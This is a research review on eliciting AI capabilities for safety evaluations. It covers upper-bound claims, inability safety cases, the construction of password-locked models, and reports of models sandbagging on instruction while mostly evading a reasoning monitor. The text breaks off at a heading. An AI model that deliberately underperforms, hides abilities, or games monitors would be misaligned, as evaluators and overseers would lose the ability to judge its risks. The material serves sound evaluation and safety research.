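# Fine-tuning elicitation without trusted demonstrations or verifiable rewards

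## What it means to elicit a capability, and to say that a model lacks one

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. It is part of evaluating large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because a model's first answer to a plain question can fall well short of its best. Evaluators at AI companies and government institutes therefore try several methods before settling on a score. They reword the prompt, allow the model more reasoning, give it tools, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on the task.

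Much of this testing concerns dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design a pathogen or break into a computer system. Developers choose safeguards partly based on the results, as Taylor, Black and colleagues point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A success is easy to interpret, but a failure does not by itself establish that the model cannot do the task, which is what the evaluator may want to conclude. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the most capable model the company has released, reports that Astra did not cross the threshold on any of four tests of novel biological design. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology, the level above the one it applied. But the same report describes evaluation scores as a lower bound on potential capabilities, because more prompting, fine-tuning or better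 surrounding software might bring out more, and this makes the scores odd support for a claim about what Astra cannot do.

### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

Researchers have no agreed definition of a capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin complained that nobody had examined what it means for a model to have one, although regulators and funders were already paying for the measurements. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues give the most useful working account for elicitation, which they describe as informal, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024).

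On their account, a model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot contain a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from a party if some prompt would bring it out but that party does not know the prompt, so a capability hidden from an auditor can be well known to the developer. Greenblatt and colleagues created such cases deliberately, with models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

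The word "some" in the definition of possession carries a lot of weight. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, uses an average instead. There a capability is present if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \ge \tau,$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the task, $p$ is a prompt drawn from the usual range of prompts, $m$ is the quality of the response and $\tau$ is a baseline. The performance must also survive small changes of wording. This is a sensible definition for someone who wants to know how a model will behave in ordinary use. A capability that appears under one prompt in a million hardly moves the average, though, and a person who knows that one prompt can use it every time. For an evaluator who wants to know the most a model could do, possession under some prompt is the relevant notion, and it is the harder one to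 rule out. Greenblatt and colleagues concede the difficulty themselves: however many prompts an evaluator has tried, a better one may exist.

The definition of possession covers what someone could get from a model through prompts alone. It leaves out what a person with access to the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) could get with a little more training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* makes a similar distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which require explicit training. When a model improves after fine-tuning, the experimenter often cannot tell whether the training uncovered an ability or taught it. This may matter less for a claim about risk, since a user who can fine-tune the model ends up with the ability either way. But the evaluator must still say how much training the claim allows for, because a large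 enough training run can teach a model things it could not do before.

### Scores as lower bounds

The dependence of a score on the method that produced it can be written down. Let $s(M,e)$ be the score of model $M$ under elicitation method $e$, and let $E$ be the set of methods that the evaluator's claim is meant to cover. The ceiling is

$$C_E(M) = \max_{e \in E}\, s(M,e).$$

Apart from chance variation, each measured score is a lower bound on the ceiling $C_E(M)$. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the ceiling and the evaluator's score. An *upper-bound claim* states that the ceiling is no higher than some level, and to support it the evaluator has to account for every method in $E$, including untried ones. A *conditional bound* makes the claim easier to support by stating an assumption or by limiting $E$, for instance to prompting and a fixed budget of fine-tuning.

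Results on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show how large the gap can be. The benchmark gives a model unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation that runs the benchmark published two sets of scores for the model in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two sets came from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can reach and what it remembers from one request to the next. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

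| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Suppose an evaluator had only the Standard harness, tried all six effort settings and took the best result as Astra's ceiling. The search would have looked thorough, but it would have put the ceiling at 62.7%, when Astra reached 99.9% with a different harness. Spending more would not have exposed the mistake, because the 99.9% run cost less ($18,817) than the 62.7% run ($26,098). More reasoning did not always help either, since on the Standard harness Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning effort.

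*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, argues that 99.9% measures OpenAI's software as much as the model. ARC Prize also treats the two harnesses as answers to different questions. The Standard figure is the fair one for comparing companies, but the objection has less force when the goal is to estimate a model's ceiling. The adapter contains no solutions to the games and relies on documented features that any developer can call, so anyone who wanted the higher performance could have had it. Astra is also not the only model to score higher with a different harness. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% on the same benchmark to clearing every level in a harness that Nvidia built.

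Treating a score as a lower bound assumes that the model earned it using the ability under test. OpenAI suspects that Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, is inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another from past years and used that to break in. Leaked test questions and loose grading can also inflate scores, and evaluators check for both. An evaluator who wants an upper bound has to worry about errors that make scores too low.

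### Under-elicitation and sandbagging

*Under-elicitation* means that a measured score lies below the model's ability, whatever the cause. Many causes are mundane. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faults in the answer-extraction software, and warns that a single failed item does not establish why the model failed. Refusals can also lower scores, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a test of dangerous knowledge consists of such requests. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as a success, the score rose to 90.00%. OpenAI calls this kind of adjusted score a conservative upper bound, which is true for refusals, but the adjustment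 does not account for questions that the model attempted and got wrong for some other fixable reason.

*Sandbagging* is strategic underperformance on an evaluation. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government institute that tests advanced models, lists it among the abilities a model would need to evade human control. A developer might also train a model to do badly when auditors test it, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions.

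The evidence that models can sandbag is better than the evidence that they do so unprompted. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers created a conflict for a model by giving it the goal of advancing mathematics and telling it that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The model did worse than when it wasn't told about the threshold, and it wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform. OpenAI directly instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had sandbagged. The same monitor had caught nearly all such questions for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.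 The test doesn't show whether Astra would sandbag without being told to.

To sandbag, a model must also recognise that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy research institute IAPS, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed that awareness in 2.3% of interactions.

An evaluator who wants a ceiling has to deal with all of these causes, because each lowers the score and a ceiling is a claim about how well the model would perform without them. Taylor and colleagues define elicitation to cover underperformance "whether caused by sandbagging or benign factors". They separate it from detection, which means finding out which models are sandbagging. In their experiment, a red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team had to identify those. The blue team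 classified one of the five correctly, and two once it was allowed to train the models. An evaluator can still set a ceiling when detection fails, because this requires the model's full performance but not knowing whether the model was sandbagging.

The possible cause of failure still affects how much evidence repeated failures provide. If the only worry is a clumsy prompt, the same poor result from twenty varied prompts is fair evidence that the model has little capability left to elicit. But if the model may be holding back, it could do so for the same reason on all twenty, so the twentieth failure adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

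### What fine-tuning needs

That weakness of prompting is a major reason to use fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which a prompt does not, so it may remove the tendency to underperform as well as the more ordinary obstacles. Fine-tuning comes in two main forms.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the evaluator collects tasks together with example answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and SFT adjusts the model's weights to make the example answers more probable, so the model learns to imitate them. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Expert iteration is a simple version of RL. In the experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues, the model answered 640 problems, and the experimenters kept the 64 best answers,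 trained the model on them by SFT, and repeated the cycle fifty times.

SFT needs good answers for the model to imitate. To support a claim about the model's ceiling, these must be *trusted demonstrations*, meaning the evaluator knows that they are correct and that whoever wrote them did not hold back. A model that imitates mediocre work may settle at a mediocre level. RL doesn't need good answers if the evaluator can judge the model's own. The judgement must be a *verifiable reward*, a score that reliably separates good answers from bad ones, such as one from an answer key or a software unit test.

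Supervised fine-tuning and RL can both fail even when the evaluator has trusted demonstrations or a verifiable reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the model may not generalise from the demonstrations, or may need more of them than anyone has. In RL, a model that never produces a good answer receives no signal to learn from. Fine-tuning also does not measure what a model would gain from tools or a better harness, so it would not have closed the gap on ARC-AGI-3.

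### Three tasks

How well an evaluator can elicit a capability depends on whether the task has trusted demonstrations, verifiable rewards, both or neither. For a mathematics competition problem with a known solution, the evaluator can use SFT to train the model on worked solutions by strong contestants, and can also use RL by marking the model's answers against the key.

No one can supply a demonstration for a theorem that has never been proved. But if the theorem is stated in a formal language that has a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, RL can reward the model for any proof the checker accepts. Without a checker, mathematicians would have to review the proofs, which is too slow for an evaluator to do for thousands of attempts during training. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that Astra had contributed to lowering a bound on the gaps between prime numbers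 from 246 to 186, and TNW (2026) observed that a result of that kind has to stand up to such review.

The last example is a ten-year plan for research into a disease, whose merit will become clear only over those years. Scientists can write plans for the model to imitate, but nobody knows which of them are good, and the best human plan may be worse than the best the model could write. A committee can grade the model's plans, but only on how convincing it finds them. If the model deliberately wrote a respectable but second-rate plan, the graders couldn't compare it with a plan they knew was better. The evaluator has neither trusted demonstrations nor a verifiable reward, but still has to decide what a run of unimpressive plans shows about the best the model can do.

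## From a failed training attempt to a capability limit: the argument and its premises

When developers claim that a model is too weak to cause some harm, they usually argue from tests that it failed. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, wrote this argument out premise by premise. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting, and six British industries already use them. The version for weak models is called an *inability argument*, because it claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The original list has six premises, which reduce to four:

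1. Proxy tasks stand for the harm. A red team (people who play the attacker) has worked out how a user or the model itself could cause the harm, and has designed safe test tasks that any model able to cause it could do.
2. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning.
3. Fine-tuning reliably elicits the ability to do the proxy tasks.
4. The model will not gain the ability during deployment.

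If all four are true, the model cannot cause the harm. Evaluators observe only the second, though, and have to argue for the others.

Evaluators use proxy tasks because the real test would be dangerous. For example, instead of asking a model to develop a bioweapon, Clymer and colleagues suggest proxies such as scoring above 50% on a set of questions related to bioweapon development. A low score is evidence that the model can't develop a bioweapon only if doing so requires the knowledge tested. It also matters whether the red team thought of the right strategies. Clymer and colleagues accept that it will miss some, but ask it to show that it is about as good at finding strategies as the attackers it represents.

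The premise about deployment can fail if the model picks up knowledge from its users, someone trains it further, or better software for using it appears. Developers can retest the model periodically and withdraw it if its scores rise, but only if nobody has stolen or published the weights.

Evaluators can gather evidence on both these premises by consulting experts or testing again. The premise that fine-tuning reliably elicits the ability is harder to support, and for some tasks it is false.

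### Why the elicitation premise needs demonstrations or rewards

Clymer and colleagues assume that red-team members do the proxy tasks themselves and then train the model on a record of what they did. They call SFT the gold standard for inability arguments and regard its failure as strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, or at least cannot succeed by the strategies in the demonstrations. They give less weight to a failed attempt at RL, because RL gives the model no direct incentive to search intelligently for better behaviour.

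In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger asked what an evaluator has to assume for each kind of test to be trustworthy. His answers for capability tests fit in a table:

| Type of test | What the evaluator must be able to do | What the model must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | Score the answers | Game the evaluation by answering badly on purpose |
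| RL on the task | Score the answers reliably enough to reward them | Exploration hacking: never trying the behaviour that would earn the reward |
| SFT on examples from the same source as the test | Produce good examples | Gradient hacking: interfering with its own training so that the training fails |

Hubinger thinks gradient hacking would be very difficult, because the model would have to predict how changes to its own workings would alter its behaviour. He therefore expects SFT evaluations to remain trustworthy until models are well beyond human ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expresses less confidence, for more mundane reasons. The evaluator may have too few demonstrations, or the model may do best with a strategy that no human would use. This disagreement concerns the right-hand column, but an evaluator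 without trusted demonstrations or verifiable rewards cannot satisfy the middle column. Hubinger recommends RL for tasks that people can score but cannot do themselves, but people can't score the ten-year research plan either.

Redwood Research breaks the elicitation premise into smaller claims: a model that would underperform on the test must also underperform during training, the training signal must penalize that underperformance, and the penalty must remove it. The second claim fails if, for example, a committee gives a respectable research plan and an excellent one the same nine out of ten because it can't see the difference. A model that holds back then gets the same score as one that does its best. Even a fully cooperative model is trained only towards what the committee finds convincing. Redwood Research adds that such training may teach a model to exploit the graders' mistakes.

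*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024) gives draft arguments about models that covertly pursue their own goals. The corresponding requirement for SFT in these arguments is that the training examples come from a source at least as capable as the model would be if it were not sandbagging. No human expert meets that requirement on a task where the model is better than all of them.

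Human effort can make up for some lack of skill. Redwood Research points out that a person can spend a week judging or constructing an action that a model produces in five minutes, so the problem may become serious only when models are far more capable than people. This is a fair point about software or mathematics, but extra effort helps much less with the research plan, because the committee can't learn how the research would turn out by reading for another week.

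### The elicitation gap and sampling error

The elicitation premise also has a numerical form. Let $g(M,e)$ be the elicitation gap that remains when an evaluator uses method $e$ on model $M$. Then, by definition,

$$C_E(M) = s(M,e) + g(M,e).$$

Let $s$ be the model's score after fine-tuning and $g$ the further ability that fine-tuning failed to elicit. If the harm becomes possible at ability $\tau$, the evaluator has to show that $s + g$ is below $\tau$, which requires an upper limit on $g$ as well as the score. The claim that fine-tuning reliably elicits an ability means that $g$ is small.

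The evaluator does not know $s$ exactly either, because a test contains a limited number of attempts. Writing $\hat{s}$ for the average that the evaluator observed,

$$C_E(M) = \hat{s} + (s - \hat{s}) + g.$$

The middle term is sampling error, and standard statistics deals with it well. Suppose a fine-tuned model attempts 60 problems, drawn at random from the task, and solves none. If its true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of 60 failures is $(1-p)^{60}$. This equals 5% when

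$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049,$$

so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. With 600 failures and no successes the limit would fall to about 0.5%.

But $p$ is the success rate of the model as the evaluator trained it, so more attempts reduce the sampling error without changing $g$. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, which are flaws in how a program handles memory. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better surrounding software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A much larger run of the original test would only have produced a more precise version of the wrong answer.

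Even for one trained model, the 5% limit applies only to a single attempt. A model that succeeds 4.9% of the time has a 95% probability of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts, which may be good enough for a user who can recognise the success. The limit also depends on the evaluator being able to recognise a success. Nobody can count the successes for the research plan, so $\hat{s}$ is a count of plans that impressed the committee.

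### Two models that the evidence cannot tell apart

Collecting more kinds of evidence may not solve the evaluator's problem. Suppose two models, A and B, give the same answers on every task that anyone can check, and the committee gives their research plans the same ratings. They still behave alike after an evaluator fine-tunes both on every existing demonstration and with every reward that anyone can compute. Now suppose that someone could train them on the real outcomes of their plans, ten years from now. B would quickly start to produce far better plans, while A would not improve at all. B has an ability that A lacks, but eliciting it requires a training signal that nobody has.

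Let $D(M)$ stand for all the evidence the evaluator has about model $M$, and let $U$ be any rule that turns such evidence into an upper bound. Since $D(A) = D(B)$, the rule must give both models the same bound. If the bound is to be correct for B, then

$$U(D(A)) = U(D(B)) \ge C_E(B),$$

where $E$ includes the training on real outcomes. The evaluator therefore cannot give A a bound below B's ceiling, however weak A is. And nothing in the evidence limits how good B might be, so the only safe bound is the highest score possible. An evaluator who wants a lower one has to assume that the model is not like B.

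Versions of this argument have circulated for some time. *The limits of black box evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical model that recognises test questions and has a weaker component answer them. It argues that researchers interpret test results using unstated assumptions, so people who start from different theories will keep disagreeing however many results come in.

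*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a formal version. It describes a model by the inputs the model can tell apart, and proves that a model which draws every distinction a weaker one draws can in principle imitate the weaker one exactly. When it does, an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot tell the two models apart. The weaker model cannot imitate the stronger one in the same way, because a model that cannot tell two inputs apart must answer both identically and will fail a test that requires different answers. Behavioural tests can therefore prove that a model draws a distinction, but unless the model cooperates, they cannot show that it doesn't.

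Mahran's theorem covers less than the thought experiment does. It concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which may be necessary for a task but isn't sufficient. It also shows that a suitable imitation exists, but not that the model could work out how to produce it. The most important limit for fine-tuning is that Mahran treats a model with new weights as a different agent. Two models with different weights can behave identically but respond differently to the same training, which is how fine-tuning might expose B on a checkable task. The thought experiment stipulates that this doesn't happen. That is reasonable when the available signals can't distinguish a good plan from an excellent one, though training on other, checkable tasks might still affect the two models differently.

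A failed training attempt can still be evidence that a model lacks an ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often a capable model would fail in the same way. Suppose a model without the ability always fails, and an evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it. If a capable model would fail after fine-tuning only 5% of the time, a failure raises the probability that the ability is absent from 50% to about 95%. If a capable model would fail 90% of the time, the probability rises to only about 53%. If a capable model is certain to fail, as B was, the probability stays at 50%.

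*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) applied this reasoning to one of the few published inability arguments. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company's evidence was the model's poor performance on tests of stealth and situational awareness. The reviewers asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in deployment. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, and the reviewers also doubted that the tests covered enough. They did not publish numerical estimates because they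 considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective. They would have needed numbers like the made-up 5% and 90% above, and there is little to base such numbers on when nobody can check the task.

### The objection that evaluations cannot give upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities, and that more thorough testing of the present kind will not change this. Researchers have no principled way to tell whether they have fully elicited a capability, and further training, better software or a new way of interacting with the model may reveal more. A model can also learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might acquire the missing skill while working on it.

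They consider fine-tuning only a partial answer. It might defeat sandbagging where people can supply the training data, for instance with known security flaws. It would not work for kinds of flaw that nobody has discovered yet, because, as they write, "We can't train on examples we don't have."

This argument seems right as an objection to unconditional upper bounds, as the case of models A and B shows, but it is less convincing as a reason to disregard negative results. Barnett and Thiergart say that a failure to elicit a capability is not strong evidence of its absence "on its own", so it could still be strong evidence when the evaluator has good reason to trust the method. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments with password-locked models suggest that evaluators can often trust SFT on good demonstrations. Barnett and Thiergart also make an exception for misuse, where the evaluator only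 has to be better at eliciting dangerous behaviour than the people who might misuse the model, and doesn't have to find the model's full potential.

### Bounds that depend on a stated effort

That exception is a conditional bound, in which the evaluator limits $E$, the set of methods that the claim covers, to what a particular group of people could do. Redwood Research calls this *human-bounding elicitation* and thinks it is fairly easy to assess, because it is mainly a comparison of labour and skill. In its example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors has more people than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled.

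Barnett and Thiergart are more cautious about the comparison. The evaluator can have advantages, such as permission to fine-tune the model and access to a version without safety training, but loses them if the weights leak. The evaluator may also be able to outdo amateurs but not a state.

A limit of this kind can still hold when nobody has demonstrations or rewards. The lone terrorist has no better examples of the task than the red team and is no better at scoring answers, so the red team's failure to elicit the ability is useful evidence about what the terrorist could achieve. The evaluator still has to assume that the model would not underperform for the red team and then do the task well for the terrorist.

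The assumption is much harder to defend when the concern is the model itself. Redwood Research uses the term *generalization-bounding elicitation* for attempts to bound what a model might do if something in deployment brings out behaviour that the tests did not. A model pursuing its own aims does not need anyone to find a good training signal before it can use the abilities it already has, and the size of the red team does not indicate how well it would use them.

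Conditional bounds are useful only if evaluators state the conditions, and often they don't. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about one test configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's evaluation reflects its own prompts, software and fine-tuning budget, and that an outsider with more computing power or a better idea may get a higher result. It concludes that independent evaluators need the resources to run their own elicitation.

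A developer also has to relate its elicitation effort to the threat it has in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies on whether they gave reasons to think their elicitation was strong enough to match that of likely attackers. One company received 50%. It had listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but had not shown that these were enough or related them to what an attacker would do.

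### Safety margins and the cyber template

A developer can also leave room for error. Clymer and colleagues recommend a *margin of safety*, meaning that the model's measured ability should be far below the dangerous level, because it is difficult to rule out that later changes, such as advances in the surrounding software, will make an AI system dangerous. They suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task, or with its components. A model that can manage only the easiest version is further from danger than one that narrowly fails the hardest.

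In the gap equation, the margin is $\tau - s$, which is sufficient if it exceeds $g$. With a sufficient margin, an inability argument can still hold when elicitation is imperfect, but the evaluator needs some idea of the size of the gap to know whether even a large margin is enough. A margin of 20 percentage points would have been too small for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, where the gap was at least 66 points with a single attempt.

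*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed worked example of an inability argument, which concerns cyberattacks. It starts from a specific threat, such as a person with some technical knowledge but no security expertise who uses a model to find flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. The developer must show that the model does not raise this person's performance to that of an apprentice in cybersecurity.

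Goemans and colleagues then divide under-elicitation into two causes: evaluators who did not try hard enough, and a model that is sandbagging. How hard evaluators must try depends on the attacker. For the most capable attackers, evaluators should keep revising prompts, software and fine-tuning until they see no more failures unrelated to ability and further work brings little improvement. Evidence from SFT supports the argument about both causes. According to the template, a model could evade SFT only after a sudden jump in ability, so the developer also checks that the model family has been improving smoothly.

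The template lists ways its argument could fail, which safety engineers call defeaters. Other people may have improved their elicitation methods without publishing them. A state may have better training data than the evaluator because it owns a private collection of security flaws. The demonstrations may also teach a strategy that doesn't suit the model, or the training may not generalise. For the first two problems, the template recommends conservative thresholds, or safety margins. It leaves the other two to whoever writes a full safety case.

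When Goemans and colleagues proposed the template in 2024, they thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. That is less reassuring now that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra can underperform on request and mostly escape a monitor that reads its reasoning. But the template is harder to extend mainly because it depends on capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises the model either retrieves the text or doesn't, so the evaluator can reward success, and security experts can demonstrate solutions. The template was therefore designed for tasks where the elicitation premise has a good chance of being true.

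Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers who lack a reliable answer key tend to argue by comparing the system with an existing one or by relying on substitutes such as expert consensus. A finding that a model's plans are no better than its predecessor's may be reassuring, but it has the same weakness as any other score, since it compares only the plans that the evaluators managed to obtain.

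### Estimating the gap with a withheld-answer test

If a bound requires an estimate of $g$, the evaluator needs to measure how much an elicitation method misses. A *withheld-answer test* does this on a task that has an answer key. The evaluator elicits the model without the key, then uses the key to measure how far the result fell short.

1. Choose a rehearsal task that has an answer key, and establish how well the model can do it, for instance by training the model with the key.
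2. Put the key away and start again from the original model. Use only the kinds of help that exist for the real task, such as mediocre demonstrations or the opinions of a committee.
3. Score the resulting model against the key, and subtract this score from the one in the first step.

Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of competition problems after training with the answer key, but only 65% after training on weaker students' solutions. The second method then falls at least 15 percentage points short of what the model can do. The evaluator would allow for a gap of at least that size on the real task.

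If a committee's opinion is the only score available on the real task, the committee should also mark the rehearsal answers without seeing the answer key. The evaluator can then check how the committee's marks relate to correctness. Without this check, the evaluator would not know what to add the 15 points to.

The method generalises the stress tests that Redwood Research describes, which draw on the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues. With password-locked models, the researchers know what the model can do because they hid the ability themselves. In a rehearsal with an ordinary model, the evaluator knows only the best score that anyone has obtained. If the true ceiling in the example is 90% and not 80%, the gap is 25 points and the rehearsal has underestimated it. Redwood Research also notes that a stress test can show only whether elicitation recovers performance that someone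 has already observed.

A single rehearsal is also weak evidence about the next task, so it makes sense to run several and allow for the largest gap observed. In the ideal case, where the real task is a random draw from the same pool as the $n$ rehearsal tasks, the probability that its gap exceeds all of theirs is at most $1/(n+1)$. Nineteen rehearsals would cap this probability at 5%.

However, the real task is not a random draw. The evaluator is interested in it because it lacks the answer key that every rehearsal task has. This is the method's main weakness. Developers can use RL extensively on tasks with clear answers, so a model may already be close to its ceiling on the rehearsal tasks and far below it elsewhere. The available help may also be worse on the real task. Weak students' solutions to competition problems are at least attempts at problems that someone has solved, whereas a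 plan for curing a disease that nobody understands is not.

Sandbagging makes the comparison even harder. A model might do its best on mathematics and hold back only on the few tasks that would affect its deployment. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, where the model underperforms only on the one that tests whether it would collude with other models. If that task is in the test half, the model is never trained on a task where it underperforms. Models deliberately built to sandbag may not help much either, if they underperform by a different mechanism from a model that learned to sandbag by itself. Hubinger thinks a model would find it difficult to hold back selectively if it could not tell which tasks humans know how to do, but he expects that it could tell in some of the most important cases.

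An evaluator can choose rehearsals that are progressively more like the real task and check whether the gap grows. For the ten-year research plan, a close match might be plans that scientists wrote ten or fifteen years ago, since their results are now on record. The committee would rate these plans without knowing the results, and the evaluator would train the model on those ratings. But the results may have been in the model's original training data, which would make it look like a better planner than it is. There are also no results for plans that nobody carried out, including any new plan the model writes.

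## What makes a demonstration good enough

An old research plan with known results can serve in a rehearsal, but that does not make it a good example to train on. If the examples are poor, a low score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may reflect them more than it reflects the model. A *trusted demonstration* therefore has to meet four conditions, and the evaluator has to know that it meets them:

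1. It is correct. Where answers vary in quality, it is at least as good as the performance that the evaluator wants to rule out.
2. It comes from the same task as the test, with problems of the same kind and difficulty.
3. The model can imitate it.
4. Its author did not hold back.

Correctness and full effort are the obvious requirements. The other two matter because correct examples have sometimes failed in experiments to restore a model's full performance, or have restored it on one task but not another.

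| Condition | Competition problem | Unproved theorem | Ten-year research plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes, the answer key confirms it | Only for proofs of other theorems | Nobody knows for ten years |
| Same task | Yes, past contests supply similar problems | Doubtful, since proved theorems may be easier | Doubtful, since old plans concern older science |
| Model can imitate it | Probably | Uncertain | Uncertain |
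| Author did not hold back | A correct solution earns full marks anyway | A valid proof is a full success anyway | Nobody can tell |

For the competition problem, the main doubt is whether imitating a published solution helps a model. The solution leaves out the author's false starts, and a model may need to write out some of its own before it reaches the answer.

An evaluator who wants a proof of the unproved theorem can train the model only on formal proofs of theorems that people have already proved. If the unproved theorem needs a new kind of idea, those proofs are examples of an easier task.

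Holding back is a serious problem for the research plan. Suppose the evaluator asks an earlier AI model to write the example plans, and that model deliberately writes respectable but second-rate ones. The committee accepts them because it can't tell that they are second-rate. SFT then teaches the new model to underperform in the same way, even if it had no tendency to sandbag.

When demonstrations do meet all four conditions, a model has little room to resist SFT. For a problem $x$ with example answer $y$, training changes the weights so as to reduce the loss

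$$L = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to that answer. If a model doing its best gives a short correct answer a probability of one half, its loss is about 0.7. If a model holding back gives it one in a million, its loss is about 13.8, and training pushes hard in the direction of the correct answer. Roger and Greenblatt make the argument in words in a post about their experiments on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. With a huge number of good examples, they think, training would force a model to do the task well unless it could interfere with the training itself. But the examples also have to be close to how the model would best do the task, and they warn that such examples may be very hard to create.

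### How to build a password-locked model

To measure how many demonstrations it takes to restore a hidden ability, experimenters need a model they know has one. Greenblatt and colleagues built such a model in three steps.

1. They obtained a set of strong answers to the task. For most tasks these came from a capable model, which they sometimes trained further on the task first.
2. They trained a much smaller model to imitate the strong answers. It learned to make a real attempt at each problem, but usually failed.
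3. They trained the original capable model on both sets of answers, so that it imitated the strong ones when the prompt contained a password and the weak ones otherwise.

If $\pi_{\text{strong}}$ and $\pi_{\text{weak}}$ are the sources of the strong and weak answers, the training set in the last step is

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\, y) : y \sim \pi_{\text{strong}}(x)\}.$$

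The password was an ordinary sentence, placed both before and after the problem, telling the model to read the problem carefully. In 80% of the examples with weak answers, the experimenters put in a wrong password so that the model would not learn to perform well in response to any odd sentence. Guessing the password afterwards did not work. In mathematics, only prompts very close to the real password raised the score; worked examples in the prompt and two common tricks for getting around a model's restrictions had no effect.

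The experimenters then fine-tuned the locked model without using the password and compared the result with the score the password gives. A convenient measure is the share of the hidden performance that training recovers,

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{password}} - s_{\text{locked}}},$$

where the three scores are those of the model after elicitation, before elicitation, and with the password. If $R = 1$, training brought back as much performance as the password does.

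### What a few good examples recovered

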